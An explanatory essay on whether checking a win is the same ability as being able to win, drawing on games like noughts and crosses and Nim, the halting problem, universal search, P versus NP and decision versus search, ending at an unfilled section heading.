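# Is recognising a win the same ability as being able to win?

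## What does it mean to check a win, and to be able to win?

Checking a win means deciding whether a finished game, or a proposed solution to a problem, meets the rule that defines success. Being able to win means having a method of achieving success that one can carry out. These seem like different abilities, since a beginner learns to recognise checkmate in minutes but may play for years without forcing it on a strong opponent. However, someone who can recognise a success can also keep trying things until one passes, so it is less obvious how different the two abilities are. The answer depends largely on how "recognising" and "being able" are defined.

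In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in the United States), two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, one with crosses and the other with noughts. The first to fill a row, column or diagonal wins. Anyone can check who has won a finished game by looking along these eight lines for three matching marks, which takes a few seconds and no experience of play. The rule used for this check, called the win condition, does not include advice about where to put a mark.

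Even recognising a win takes some learning. According to teaching notes from the University of Northern Iowa, young children often miss the diagonals, and some beginners do not grasp that the first line wins. If two such children play on, the full grid can contain both a line of crosses and a line of noughts, and nobody can tell from it who won. Strictly, the win condition applies to the sequence of moves, and the final grid is enough only because players normally stop at the first line.

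Playing well takes much more than checking for a win. *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe* (1993) found that children's play follows rules and that they add new rules one at a time. In a short but complete set of rules, the player makes the first available move from this list: finish a line; block the opponent's line; make a fork, a move that creates two threats at once, of which the opponent can block only one; stop the opponent from forking; take the centre; take the corner opposite an opponent's corner; take any corner; take a side. A player who follows this list never loses, and two such players always draw. The list isn't part of the rules of the game, but all of it follows from them.

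### A finished win, a won position and a winning method

Suppose crosses opens in the top left corner and noughts answers in the middle of the top row. There is no completed line yet, but crosses can already force a win. Crosses takes the centre and threatens to complete the diagonal, so noughts has to block in the bottom right corner. Crosses then takes the bottom left corner, which threatens both the left column and the other diagonal, and noughts can block only one of them. An unfinished position like this, from which one side can force a win whatever the other side does, is called a won position. Recognising one requires following the opponent's possible replies to the end of the game, not just checking the eight lines. That takes about a minute here but may be infeasible in chess.

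Recognising that a given method always wins is a different task again. No method can force a win from the empty grid in noughts and crosses, so the most one could recognise there is that a method never loses. No single game or position establishes that, because the claim covers every game played with the method. A patient person could check the list of rules above case by case, since the grid has only 765 different positions when rotations and reflections count as the same.

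People can partly judge a method before they use it. *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains*, by Siegler and Crowley, reports experiments in which nine-year-olds who did not yet make forks judged forking to be smarter than their own habit of completing lines and blocking. Similarly, five-year-olds who still added by counting up from one judged it just as smart to count on from the larger number, and they preferred this to an equally unfamiliar but illegitimate technique. The nine-year-olds saw merit in a strategy they did not yet use, but that falls well short of seeing that a strategy cannot lose.

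### The safe

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, considers Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination, 448-961-5237. She would recognise success, because she would see the door swing open. She is also physically able to dial any ten digits, including the right ones, so there is a sequence of movements she could make now that would open the safe. Yet we would naturally say that Maisy cannot open it.

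Schwarz explains this by distinguishing two readings of "can". Someone can do a thing *effectively* if some intention available to her would cause her to do it, whether or not she realises this. Maisy can open the safe in this sense, because intending to dial 448-961-5237 would cause her to open it. To be able to do a thing *transparently*, she must also know which intention would work, and Maisy does not. Part of the evidence is how people assign blame. Schwarz points out that if opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, nobody would blame Maisy for leaving it shut, although the right act was under her control. Also, "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" sounds as false as "Maisy can open the safe", presumably because supposing that this is the combination doesn't give Maisy knowledge of it.

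People talking about games switch between the readings. An annotator who writes that White could have won with a rook sacrifice on move 30 means that a winning move was open to White, who may have had no idea of it. Against an opponent who can reply, one good move is seldom enough. White would need a winning strategy, which is a rule that gives a move for every situation and wins against every possible reply. A winning strategy can also exist without anyone having it, just as the combination exists without Maisy having it. To be able to win, a player must have the method and be able to carry it out. A player can meet the first requirement without meeting the second, just as a runner may know that matching Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds over 100 metres means averaging about 10.4 metres a second and be no nearer to doing it.

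However, a player can have a method without understanding it. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, mention a person who wins at chess without knowing the rules, by following instructions written out beforehand. That person can win but could not tell anyone that they had won. The chickens that played noughts and crosses in arcades in the mid-1970s are a less clear case, because the method belonged to a computer, which chose each move and showed it to the bird with a light that the human opponent could not see.

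### Four claims

People who compare checking with winning tend to hold one or more of these views:

1. Checking a win and being able to win are one ability.
2. They are one ability in principle and differ only in cost.
3. Checking is always the easier of the two.
4. Each can exist without the other.

Maisy and the chess player with the written instructions both count against the view that the abilities are the same. Maisy's case does not yet rule out the view that they differ only in how much time and effort they take. A defender of that view will say that she can tell an open door from a shut one, so she can try all ten billion combinations in turn, though at ten seconds each this would take more than three thousand years. The view that checking is always easier is the riskiest of the four, since a single exception refutes it. The view that each ability can exist without the other might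 be true of people with an afternoon to spare and false of an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, so we can't assess it without saying who is reasoning and how long they have.

### What a procedure can settle

The theory of computation gives "in principle" and "cost" exact meanings. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or a machine can follow without judgement or luck. A type of yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm stops with the right answer for every instance. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable, because one can try every smaller number greater than 1 as a divisor. "Does this grid contain a line of three crosses?" is also decidable.

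The definition is about types of question because the existence of an algorithm is interesting only when one procedure has to handle an unlimited number of cases. An algorithm certainly exists for the single question of whether White can force a win in chess from the starting position. If one program only prints "yes" and another only prints "no", one of them gives the right answer. But we can know that such an algorithm exists without knowing which program it is, and Maisy has the same problem with her ten digits.

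The standard undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. This is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose that some algorithm, H, answered every such question correctly. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If H returns "stops", D loops for ever, and if H returns "runs for ever", D stops. When D receives its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong either way, so no such algorithm can exist.

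One can still confirm that a program stops by running it and waiting. If it never stops, the wait never ends, and no amount of waiting justifies a no, because the program might stop a second later. Stopping is therefore a confirmable criterion (the textbook term is semi-decidable), meaning that some procedure gives a yes whenever the criterion holds but may run forever when it does not. The opposite criterion, that a program never stops, is not even confirmable. If it were, one could run the two confirming procedures side by side until one gave a yes, and so decide the halting problem, which is impossible. A win condition can therefore be exact and still allow no check that is sure to finish.

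Decidability sets no limit on running time, so a procedure that stops after a trillion years still qualifies. For feasibility, theorists usually ask whether a procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. At *n* = 60, *n*² is 3,600 steps, while 2ⁿ, which outgrows every fixed power, is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ steps, or some 36 years at a billion steps a second. Polynomial time is only a rough guide to feasibility, since a running time of *n*¹⁰⁰ counts as polynomial but is useless in practice. And because it describes growth, it doesn't apply to a single fixed object like the ordinary chessboard. To apply it to chess, one has to imagine the game on larger and larger boards.

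How hard a claim is to check also depends on what the checker receives. A certificate is extra information that comes with a claim and makes it easy to check. Discovering by hand that 8,633 is not a prime number takes a while, but anyone who is also given the numbers 89 and 97 only has to multiply them. For the claim that a program stops, the certificate can be the number of steps it takes, because the checker then knows how long to run it. For the claim that some sequence of turns will open Maisy's safe, the certificate can be the combination, which is also what she needs to open it. A photograph of the open safe would prove that somebody had opened it, but would not help Maisy to do so.

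### Two programs that know the rules of chess

*Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, begins with an imaginary conversation between two chess programs about to play each other. The first asks whether the second knows the rules of chess, and the second says it does. The first says that the second therefore knows whether White has a forced win from the start. After some thought, the second agrees, and they conclude that there is no reason to play.

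The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, but a program can know the rules without knowing the answer. Chess is finite, provided that its drawing rules bring every game to an end, and in a finite game of this kind one can work backwards from the final positions to the first move. Both programs embody the latest research, but neither they nor the fastest foreseeable computers could search the whole tree of possible games. Each program has nevertheless concluded that it knows whether White can win, because the rules settle the question and it knows the rules. This inference assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. Neither program can say yes or no when asked whether White can win.

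The assumption had a respectable origin. Konolige (1983), in *A Deductive Model of Belief*, the announcement of his thesis defence, traced it to the formal models of belief behind most AI systems of the time, and illustrated it with the same question about White. Artemov and Kuznets set out how it gets in. Write K*A* for "the agent knows *A*". The usual logics of knowledge contain the principle

K(*A* → *B*) → (K*A* → K*B*),

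which means that an agent who knows *A*, and knows that *A* implies *B*, also knows *B*. They add that the agent knows whatever the logic itself can prove. Each principle looks like a modest demand on a rational agent. But neither keeps count. The agent draws one conclusion, then another from that, and since even a very long proof consists of short steps, the agent ends up knowing every consequence of its beliefs at no cost in time. Artemov and Kuznets give the factoring of very large numbers as a second example. All the information that one needs to find the factors is already present in the number, and the computation may be out of reach all the same.

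One way to repair the model is to describe the agent's reasoning as well as its beliefs. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, gives the agent a starting set of beliefs and a process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. A chess program can then believe the rules without having any belief about White's prospects. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) compare their own model with Konolige's and study when one agent can soundly infer another's beliefs by using its own computation to simulate the other's. This kind of simulation would have prevented the SRI programs' mistake. The questioner would have run its own search on the opening position, found no answer in the time available, and had no grounds for concluding that its opponent knew the answer.

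Another repair is to count the steps of reasoning, as in a proposal by Duc that Artemov and Kuznets discuss. K⁰ is what an agent actually knows, Kⁿ is what it can know after *n* steps, and K^∃ is what it could work out eventually. In this notation, the SRI programs treated K^∃ as K⁰. Only knowledge with a small *n* is much use to a player with a clock running. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) describes actual knowledge as the conclusions "available for informing actions", and a forced win that would take a thousand years to work out cannot inform the next move.

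Maisy lacks information, while the chess programs have all the information but not enough time. The combination does not follow from anything Maisy knows, so she cannot work it out by thinking. Somebody has to tell her, or she has to try the dial. Schwarz also attributes missing information to another character, Cyril, who cannot recite the first ten digits of π. That seems too hasty, because if Cyril knows what π is and how to calculate it, the digits follow from what he already knows, and an hour with pencil and paper would give him the ability to recite them.

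The amount of reasoning needed to get from the rules to the answer matters a great deal in practice. Artemov and Kuznets point out that, to a game theorist, noughts and crosses is not much different from chess. Yet anyone can memorise a non-losing strategy for noughts and crosses, while nobody had one for chess when they wrote in 2014. They review several accounts that limit what an agent knows, for instance to the facts on some list or the facts that the agent has thought of. Such an account can explain why a player walks into checkmate when he hasn't thought of the opponent's move. It cannot explain why only careless players lose at noughts and crosses, while even careful players lose at chess. They argue that explaining this difference requires measuring how much reasoning each game takes.

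## If you can check a win, can you find one by trying everything?

A simple argument supports the view that checking and winning differ only in the effort they take. Anyone who can list the candidates and check each one can go down the list until one passes. Computer scientists call this generate and test. It requires no skill at the task beyond checking, and it finds a success if the list contains one. Maisy could open her safe this way, though the search might take longer than her lifetime.

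John McCarthy generalised the argument in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956). He called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm every correct solution but may run for ever on a wrong one, so the win condition need not be decidable.

Turing machines are simple mathematical models of computers, and they can carry out any test that an algorithm can. Solving a well-defined problem therefore amounts to finding an input for which a given machine produces a given output. McCarthy called this inverting the function that the machine computes. For example, if the machine multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, inverting its function for the output 8,633 means finding 89 and 97.

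A search that tests candidates one at a time gets stuck if the test runs for ever on one of them. McCarthy's solution was to give each candidate a limited number of steps and come back to it later with more. One way to do this is to work in stages, where stage *k* runs the test on the first *k* candidates for *k* steps each. If the seventh candidate is correct and the test needs 500 steps to confirm it, the search finds it at stage 500, after fewer than 42 million steps in total, even if the test would run for ever on the first six.

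McCarthy did not think this was a very practical method. He compared it to looking for a mathematical proof by reading every possible English essay. Even if the essays are just 100 characters long and use only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ of them.

His diagnosis was that such a search has no way to detect partial success. Maisy's safe stays shut whether she has nine digits right or none. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, she could find the digits one at a time, in at most a hundred tries instead of ten billion. McCarthy also observed that knowing a property of the solution is useful mainly when it lets you list only the candidates that have it. If Maisy learns that the combination ends in 7, she can skip nine-tenths of the list, but she saves nothing if she still dials every combination and just notes which ones end in 7.

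### What the argument requires

Generate and test depends on several conditions. One is that the solution must be finite, so that a search through a list of candidates can reach it. For instance, no finite decimal has a square of exactly 2, so a search through the finite decimals never reaches √2, although it can get as close as one likes.

A solution also has to exist. If there is none, a search through a finite list will show this as long as every check stops, but a search through an infinite list will never end. McCarthy notes that no machine can fix this in general, because no machine can confirm that there is no solution in every case where none exists.

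McCarthy assumes that a failed attempt leaves the other candidates available. That is true of calculations on paper, but many safes lock after a few wrong combinations, and a chess player cannot take back a losing move and try another.

Some tasks have no suitable test. McCarthy's example is a problem with more or less satisfactory answers, where nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether the answer they have could be improved. Someone writing a wedding speech, for instance, may have a decent draft but no way to test whether they should stop revising it.

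Finally, the argument requires unlimited time. When all these conditions hold, anyone who can check a success can also find one, and the two abilities differ only in how much time they take. But being able to win means having a method that one can carry out, and nobody can search through 10¹⁴³ essays. So it matters a great deal how much time a cleverer search can save.

### Levin's universal search

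McCarthy wanted to compare searching machines by their speed, but he saw that none could be as fast as every other machine on every problem. A machine that always outputs the same number is very hard to beat when that number happens to be the answer. But in 1973 Leonid Levin, then working in the Soviet Union, published a universal search method that is as fast as any other up to a constant factor. It searches through programs that might produce an answer, rather than through the answers themselves.

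*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes how such a search works. Every program is a finite string of 0s and 1s, so the search can list them all. It runs them side by side and gives a program of *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, so each extra bit halves a program's share. An arbitrary program can output anything, so the search tests each program's output when the program stops, and ends when an output passes.

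Hutter also describes a simpler version by Li and Vitányi, which runs the programs one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets half the steps, program 2 gets a quarter, and program *k* gets one in 2ᵏ. If program 10 can find a solution and check it in a million steps, the whole search takes at most 1,024,000,512 steps, about a thousand times as many. This factor stays the same however large the problem is. If program 10 needs *n*² steps on a problem of size *n*, the search needs about 1,024*n*². You can run the search without knowing which program can find a solution, or even that one can.

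The search works well when a short, fast program produces the solution. If Maisy's combination were 314-159-2653, a short program that calculates the digits of π would find it fairly early. If the combination has no pattern, any program that prints it has to contain it in some form, and ten arbitrary digits take about 33 bits. The search is then slower by a factor of at least 2³³, or nearly nine billion, so Maisy would do no better than by dialling every combination.

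The constant factor is enormous for programs of realistic length. A program of 1,000 bits, which is only as long as 125 characters of text, slows the search by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, a paper based on a 2021 conference talk, Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov was unimpressed by the idea and thought it too abstract.

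Levin suspects that the factor need not be so large. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so we must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing built in. A good universal search would need a programming language that wastes hardly any bits, since each wasted bit doubles the time, and he thinks our shared sense of what is neat and what is cumbersome may serve as that language. He admits that this is just a feeling. Human successes alone are also limited evidence, because we don't know how many equally short proofs mathematicians have looked for and missed. Levin leaves it as an open mathematical question whether one of the hardest search problems has an algorithm that no other algorithm can beat tenfold, even on some infinite subset of cases.

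### P, NP and what the difference would show

The best-known question about how hard it is to find solutions concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. No certificate passes the check when the correct answer is no. Every problem in P is also in NP, because someone who can quickly work out the answer can ignore the certificate.

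For example, a host is choosing among three possible guests. At least one of Ann and Ben must come. If Ann comes, Cal must come too, and Ben and Cal must not both come. As a logical formula, this is

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes such a formula true. It is in NP because a suitable guest list serves as the certificate, and you can check the list by reading through the conditions once. With 20 possible guests there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 lists, which would take about 12 days to check at one per second. With 300 guests there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lists.

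P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, which would make the two classes the same. Kurt Gödel raised a version of it for mathematical proofs in a 1956 letter. SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every other problem in NP.

Problems sometimes turn out to be easier than they looked. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime was in NP, but no one showed it was in P until three computer scientists in Kanpur did so in 2002.

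A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no algorithm decides SAT, or any other NP-complete problem, in polynomial time on all inputs. Solutions to these problems can be checked quickly, but no general method would find them quickly. Many other problems would still be easy both to check and to solve. The proof would not show that typical SAT formulas are hard, since an algorithm could be quick on nearly all formulas and slow on a few. Nor would it show that trying every candidate is the best possible method, because there are many running times between polynomial and exponential. It would also leave open whether factoring is hard, because nobody has shown that factoring is as hard as SAT.

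A proof that P = NP might be of little practical use either, since a polynomial running time can still be far too long.

Even very large instances of a hard problem can sometimes be solved. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Deciding whether there is a round trip within a given distance is NP-complete, yet in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a trip of 855,597 units that turned out to be the shortest possible. Proving that it was the shortest took another fourteen months, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. Anyone could add up the distances to confirm that the trip was no longer than 855,597 units. But the trip itself doesn't prove that no shorter one exists, so researchers had to rule out every alternative. How easy it was to recognise Helsgaun's success therefore depends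 on whether winning meant finding a short enough trip or the shortest one.

### The state of the question in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. Eurasia Review reported on 3 December 2026 that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed it as unsolved. The dramatic announcements of the preceding weeks concern different questions.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT (SAT with at most three variables per condition) takes exponential time. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the claimed algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial, so it would not settle P versus NP. Software had checked a formal version of the proof, but specialists had not yet reviewed it independently.

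Even if the proof is correct, it would have no practical effect. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses the proof's own parameters to calculate when the algorithm starts to improve on exhaustive search, without judging whether the proof is correct. Even the faster of the algorithm's two versions still tries everything on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large. A correct proof would teach theorists something important about how running times grow, but it would not help the host with 300 possible guests.

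About a month later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns calculating polynomials by addition and multiplication. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, the result does not imply P ≠ NP, and there was no documented full review by human mathematicians. Experts differed on how much closer it brings a proof of P ≠ NP. Root.cz quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson as saying he felt for the first time that such a proof may not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford was more cautious, saying that the classical problem still needs new mathematical methods, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

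### Finding a solution with 21 questions

P and NP contain yes-or-no problems, but the host wants a guest list, and knowing only that one exists is not much use to her. For SAT, this makes little difference. Suppose she can consult somebody who only answers whether a given formula has a solution, and always answers correctly.

With Ann, Ben and Cal, she first asks about the whole formula, and the answer is yes. She adds the condition that Ann comes, and the answer is still yes, so she keeps Ann. She then adds the condition that Ben comes, and the answer is no, because Ann's presence requires Cal, and Ben and Cal must not both come. She doesn't need to ask about leaving Ben out, because she already knows that some solution includes Ann, and that solution can't include Ben. She adds Cal and gets a yes, so she has her list after four questions about three possible guests.

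With 20 variables, the same method takes one question at the start and one for each variable, so 21 questions replace up to 1,048,576 checks. With 300 variables, it takes 301 questions. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could answer these questions, so finding solutions would also be feasible in the theorists' sense.

The answerer, though, can tell whether an unfinished guest list can still be completed, whereas checking a finished one only requires reading the conditions. This is closer to recognising a won position than to checking a win, except that there is no opponent. The host gets a warning as soon as she makes a choice that rules out every solution. This is the partial success that McCarthy's search lacked, like the click of a lock at each correct digit. So the 21 questions show that someone who can already recognise which beginnings lead to a solution can find one quickly. They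 do not show that being able to check a finished solution is enough. Whether those beginnings can be recognised quickly is the P versus NP question again.

If P = NP, then some program finds solutions to satisfiable formulas in polynomial time by computing the answers to such questions. Levin's universal search runs every program, including this one, and is slower by at most a constant factor, so it would also find those solutions in polynomial time. *On Optimal Inverters* gives the equivalent statement, due to Gurevich, that if an optimal search of this kind does not run in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas, then P ≠ NP. So if P = NP, we can already write down a polynomial-time method for solving satisfiable formulas, but we don't know that it runs in polynomial time, and the constant factor might make it useless. Universal search never stops on a formula without a solution, which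 is why Hutter excludes the yes-or-no version of SAT from the problems it can handle.

Whether finding and deciding are equivalent also depends on how much running time is allowed. Asking 301 questions instead of one makes little difference if any polynomial running time is acceptable. It matters more if the time may grow only slightly faster than the length of the formula, because even reading a long formula hundreds of times then takes too long. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar show that if the equivalence held for SAT under such a limit, every problem in NP would have an algorithm only somewhat slower than polynomial, which they consider unlikely. The questions are also hard to ask all at once, because each depends on the previous answers. *Are search and decision problems computationally equivalent?* examines whether many processors working in parallel could avoid asking them one after another.

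### When knowing that a solution exists does not help

The method works for SAT because fixing one variable in a formula leaves a shorter formula, which the same answerer can handle. This isn't true of every problem. Since 2002 we have had a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a number has any divisor other than 1 and itself, but it can report that 8,633 has one without producing 89 or 97. For large numbers, finding the divisors may be infeasible. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, whose factors take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find.

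A slightly different question would be enough. Somebody who could always answer "does this number have a divisor between 2 and *k*?" could find the smallest one by repeatedly halving the range. For 8,633, whose smaller factor can be at most 92, this would take at most seven questions. So one yes-or-no ability would give us the factors while another, as far as anyone knows, does not.

Factoring is only suggestive evidence, because someone may yet find a fast algorithm for it. *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1994) goes further by constructing a problem in NP whose solutions no polynomial-time method can find, even when it gets instant answers about whether any instance of the problem has a solution.

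Bellare and Goldwasser's result depends on an assumption about double exponential time, which allows on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. They assume that some problems can be checked in this much time with the right certificate, but cannot be decided in it without one. They call the assumption natural, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. Their problem, like any other exception, cannot be NP-complete, because finding reduces to deciding for all NP-complete problems. These are the hardest problems in NP, and they include SAT, so the answerer's help is enough to find a solution there.

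### If you can find a solution, can you check one?

Being able to solve a problem can also make it possible to check answers to it. If someone can reliably solve a type of problem, and each problem has exactly one right answer, they can check a proposed answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing. Anyone who can multiply can check a claimed product this way.

A checker of this kind saves no work, since every check involves solving the problem in full. It also inherits the solver's errors. A pupil who thinks 7 × 8 is 54 will mark 56 as wrong and accept 54.

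*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats marking a response as deciding whether it belongs to the set of correct answers to the question. If the set has one member, comparing the response with that member is enough. Most interesting questions have many correct answers, often because there are many ways to word the same point, and nobody can list them all. This is less of a problem in mathematics. A half can appear as 1/2, 0.5 or 17/34, but simple rules can usually establish that these are equal.

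Their experiments show how much a known answer helps. They had the language model DeepSeek v3 mark another model's responses to a set of mathematics questions, then measured its agreement with a rule-based marking program on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement rose from 0.72 when DeepSeek v3 had no reference answer to 0.98 when it only had to compare each response with one. A far smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters against DeepSeek's 671 billion, reached 0.97 by comparing. So most of the difficulty lay in knowing the right answer, which a reliable solver can supply.

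When a problem has several right answers, checking by comparison can go wrong even if the solver never makes a mistake. The host's three conditions allow two guest lists: Ann and Cal, or Ben alone. A solver that always produces Ann and Cal would reject Ben alone if it checked by comparing. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a loop. Matching a proposed graph to a reference graph means working out whether the two have the same structure, which can be harder than looking for a loop. It is also the wrong test, because a graph with a different structure may contain a loop too.

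A solver that accepts extra conditions can avoid this problem. The host can require that Ben comes and that Ann and Cal stay away, then ask for a solution. The solver will return one only if Ben alone is an acceptable list. This is the 21-question method in reverse, with the whole candidate written into the problem from the start. The solver must handle any added conditions and reliably report when there is no solution.

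Someone who knows only one solution lacks this flexibility. A child who has memorised "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" can produce a sentence with every letter of the alphabet on request. But comparing other sentences with it would only show her which ones are copies. To find out whether a new sentence contains every letter, she has to go through the alphabet.

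## Against an opponent, does recognising a won position give you the win?

The host with three possible guests could draw up the whole list herself. Now suppose she decides whether to invite Ann, then Ben decides whether to come, and then she decides about Cal. Her conditions are the same, but she can no longer be sure of meeting them. If she invites Ann, Ben can come too, and she can't then meet both the condition that Cal comes if Ann does and the condition that Cal stays away if Ben does. If she leaves Ann out, Ben can stay at home, which breaks the condition that at least one of the two must come.

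A puzzle has a solution if some set of choices works. In a game, a player can force a win only if her choices work against every reply. In logical notation, the puzzle asks whether

∃A ∃B ∃C (the conditions hold),

where ∃A means "there is a choice about Ann". The game asks whether

∃A ∀B ∃C (the conditions hold),

where ∀B means "for every choice about Ben". The first statement is true and the second is false. In a longer game the pattern continues: there is a move such that for every reply there is a move such that for every reply, and so on until the game ends. Logicians call this quantifier alternation, because "there is" and "for every" are quantifiers.

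Alternation also makes a win harder to certify. One satisfactory guest list proves that the puzzle has a solution, but a proof that White can force checkmate in five moves has to include White's answer to everything Black might do. If Black has 30 legal replies each time, White's fifth move alone may need 30⁴ = 810,000 entries. A record of one game that White won in five moves proves much less, because Black may have played badly.

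### Working backwards from the end

Fraenkel (1996), in *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess*, begins with a game that one can work out completely. In a version with counters, two players start with eight and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

If no counters are left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. If one, two or three are left, the player to move can take them all. If four are left, every move leaves one, two or three, so the opponent wins. If five, six or seven are left, the player to move can win by leaving four. If eight are left, every move leaves five, six or seven, so the player to move loses if the opponent plays correctly.

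| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses |

The same two rules produce every entry after the first. The player to move wins if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and loses if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. This method is called backward induction. It can save a lot of work, since there are 81 ways to play out the game from eight counters but only nine positions to label.

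Textbooks often credit backward induction to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. Schwalbe and Walker translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and found no backward induction in it. They think the first proof by that method appeared in 1944, in a book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Zermelo showed how to define a won position without mentioning psychological notions such as a "perfect player". His analysis is the basis of the result that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw.

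### Looking one move ahead

If a game has to end, a player who can tell whether any position is won for her can win from any won position, even with no other skill at the game. On each turn, she considers every legal move and plays one that leads to another won position. There must be such a move, since otherwise she could not force a win. The opponent's reply also leaves her in a won position, because a won position is one she can win whatever the opponent does. So she stays in won positions until the game ends, and it can only end with her winning.

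This is the truest version of the claim that recognising a win and being able to win are one ability. She does not need to plan, because if she has 35 legal moves, she makes at most 35 judgements and then plays. The 21 questions about a guest list worked the same way.

Conversely, someone who plays perfectly for both sides can find out whether a position is won by playing it out against herself. In a game that always ends after a modest number of moves, this takes little work beyond choosing the moves.

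However, the game must be finite, and its positions must not repeat. With infinitely many possible moves, there may even be a winning strategy that no computer program can follow. A finite game can also be too long to finish. Fraenkel separates three tasks: working out who can win, working out the next move, and completing the win. Suppose the game with counters starts from a number with 100 digits that ends in 37. The last two digits are enough to show that the first player can win by taking one counter, because that leaves a multiple of four. But completing the win takes her more than 10⁹⁸ moves. Fraenkel is willing to call this a reasonable strategy, although nobody could make that many moves.

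Another of his examples, Nimania, needs even less skill. The game starts with a single whole number. On the *k*th move, a player lowers one of the numbers by 1 and, unless it has reached 0, adds *k* more copies of the lowered number. Zeros disappear, and whoever removes the last number wins. From 2, the first player leaves two 1s, the opponent removes one and the first player removes the other. Fraenkel reports that the first player can win from any starting number. From 4 upwards, she can move at random most of the time and only has to pay attention near the end. But the opponent can make a game that starts from 4 last more than 2⁴⁴ moves, or over half a million years at one move a second.

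### Nim

In Nim, a won position is easy to recognise once you know how. Players take turns removing one or more tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. Suppose the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5. To see who can win, you write each number in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones, then put 0 under each column with an even number of 1s and 1 under each column with an odd number.

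| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The player to move loses if the binary sum is zero and wins otherwise. Here it is 010, so she can win by making it zero. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in the twos column. Changing that digit turns 011 into 001, so she takes two tokens and leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5. This is the only one of her twelve legal moves that wins. If the opponent now reduces the 5 to 2, the sum is 111, and she restores zero by reducing the 4 to 3.

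The method works because a move changes exactly one heap. If every column is even, any move changes at least one of that heap's digits and so makes some column odd. If some columns are odd, the player can make them all even by picking a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in every odd column. The leftmost of those digits goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. A player who always leaves a sum of zero therefore makes the last move, which empties the last heap.

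The rules of Nim don't involve binary numbers, and a beginner who can see that all the heaps are empty may have no idea who is winning at 3, 4 and 5. The binary method also stops working after a small change to the rules. Wythoff's game is played with two heaps, and a player may also take the same number from both. Two equal heaps lose for the player to move in Nim, but in Wythoff's game she can win by taking everything at once. The losing positions for the player to move now include 1 and 2, 3 and 5, and 4 and 7. Fraenkel could still identify these pairs in polynomial time, but in 1996 he knew of no polynomial method for computing the further values needed to play several such games side by side.

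### When positions can repeat

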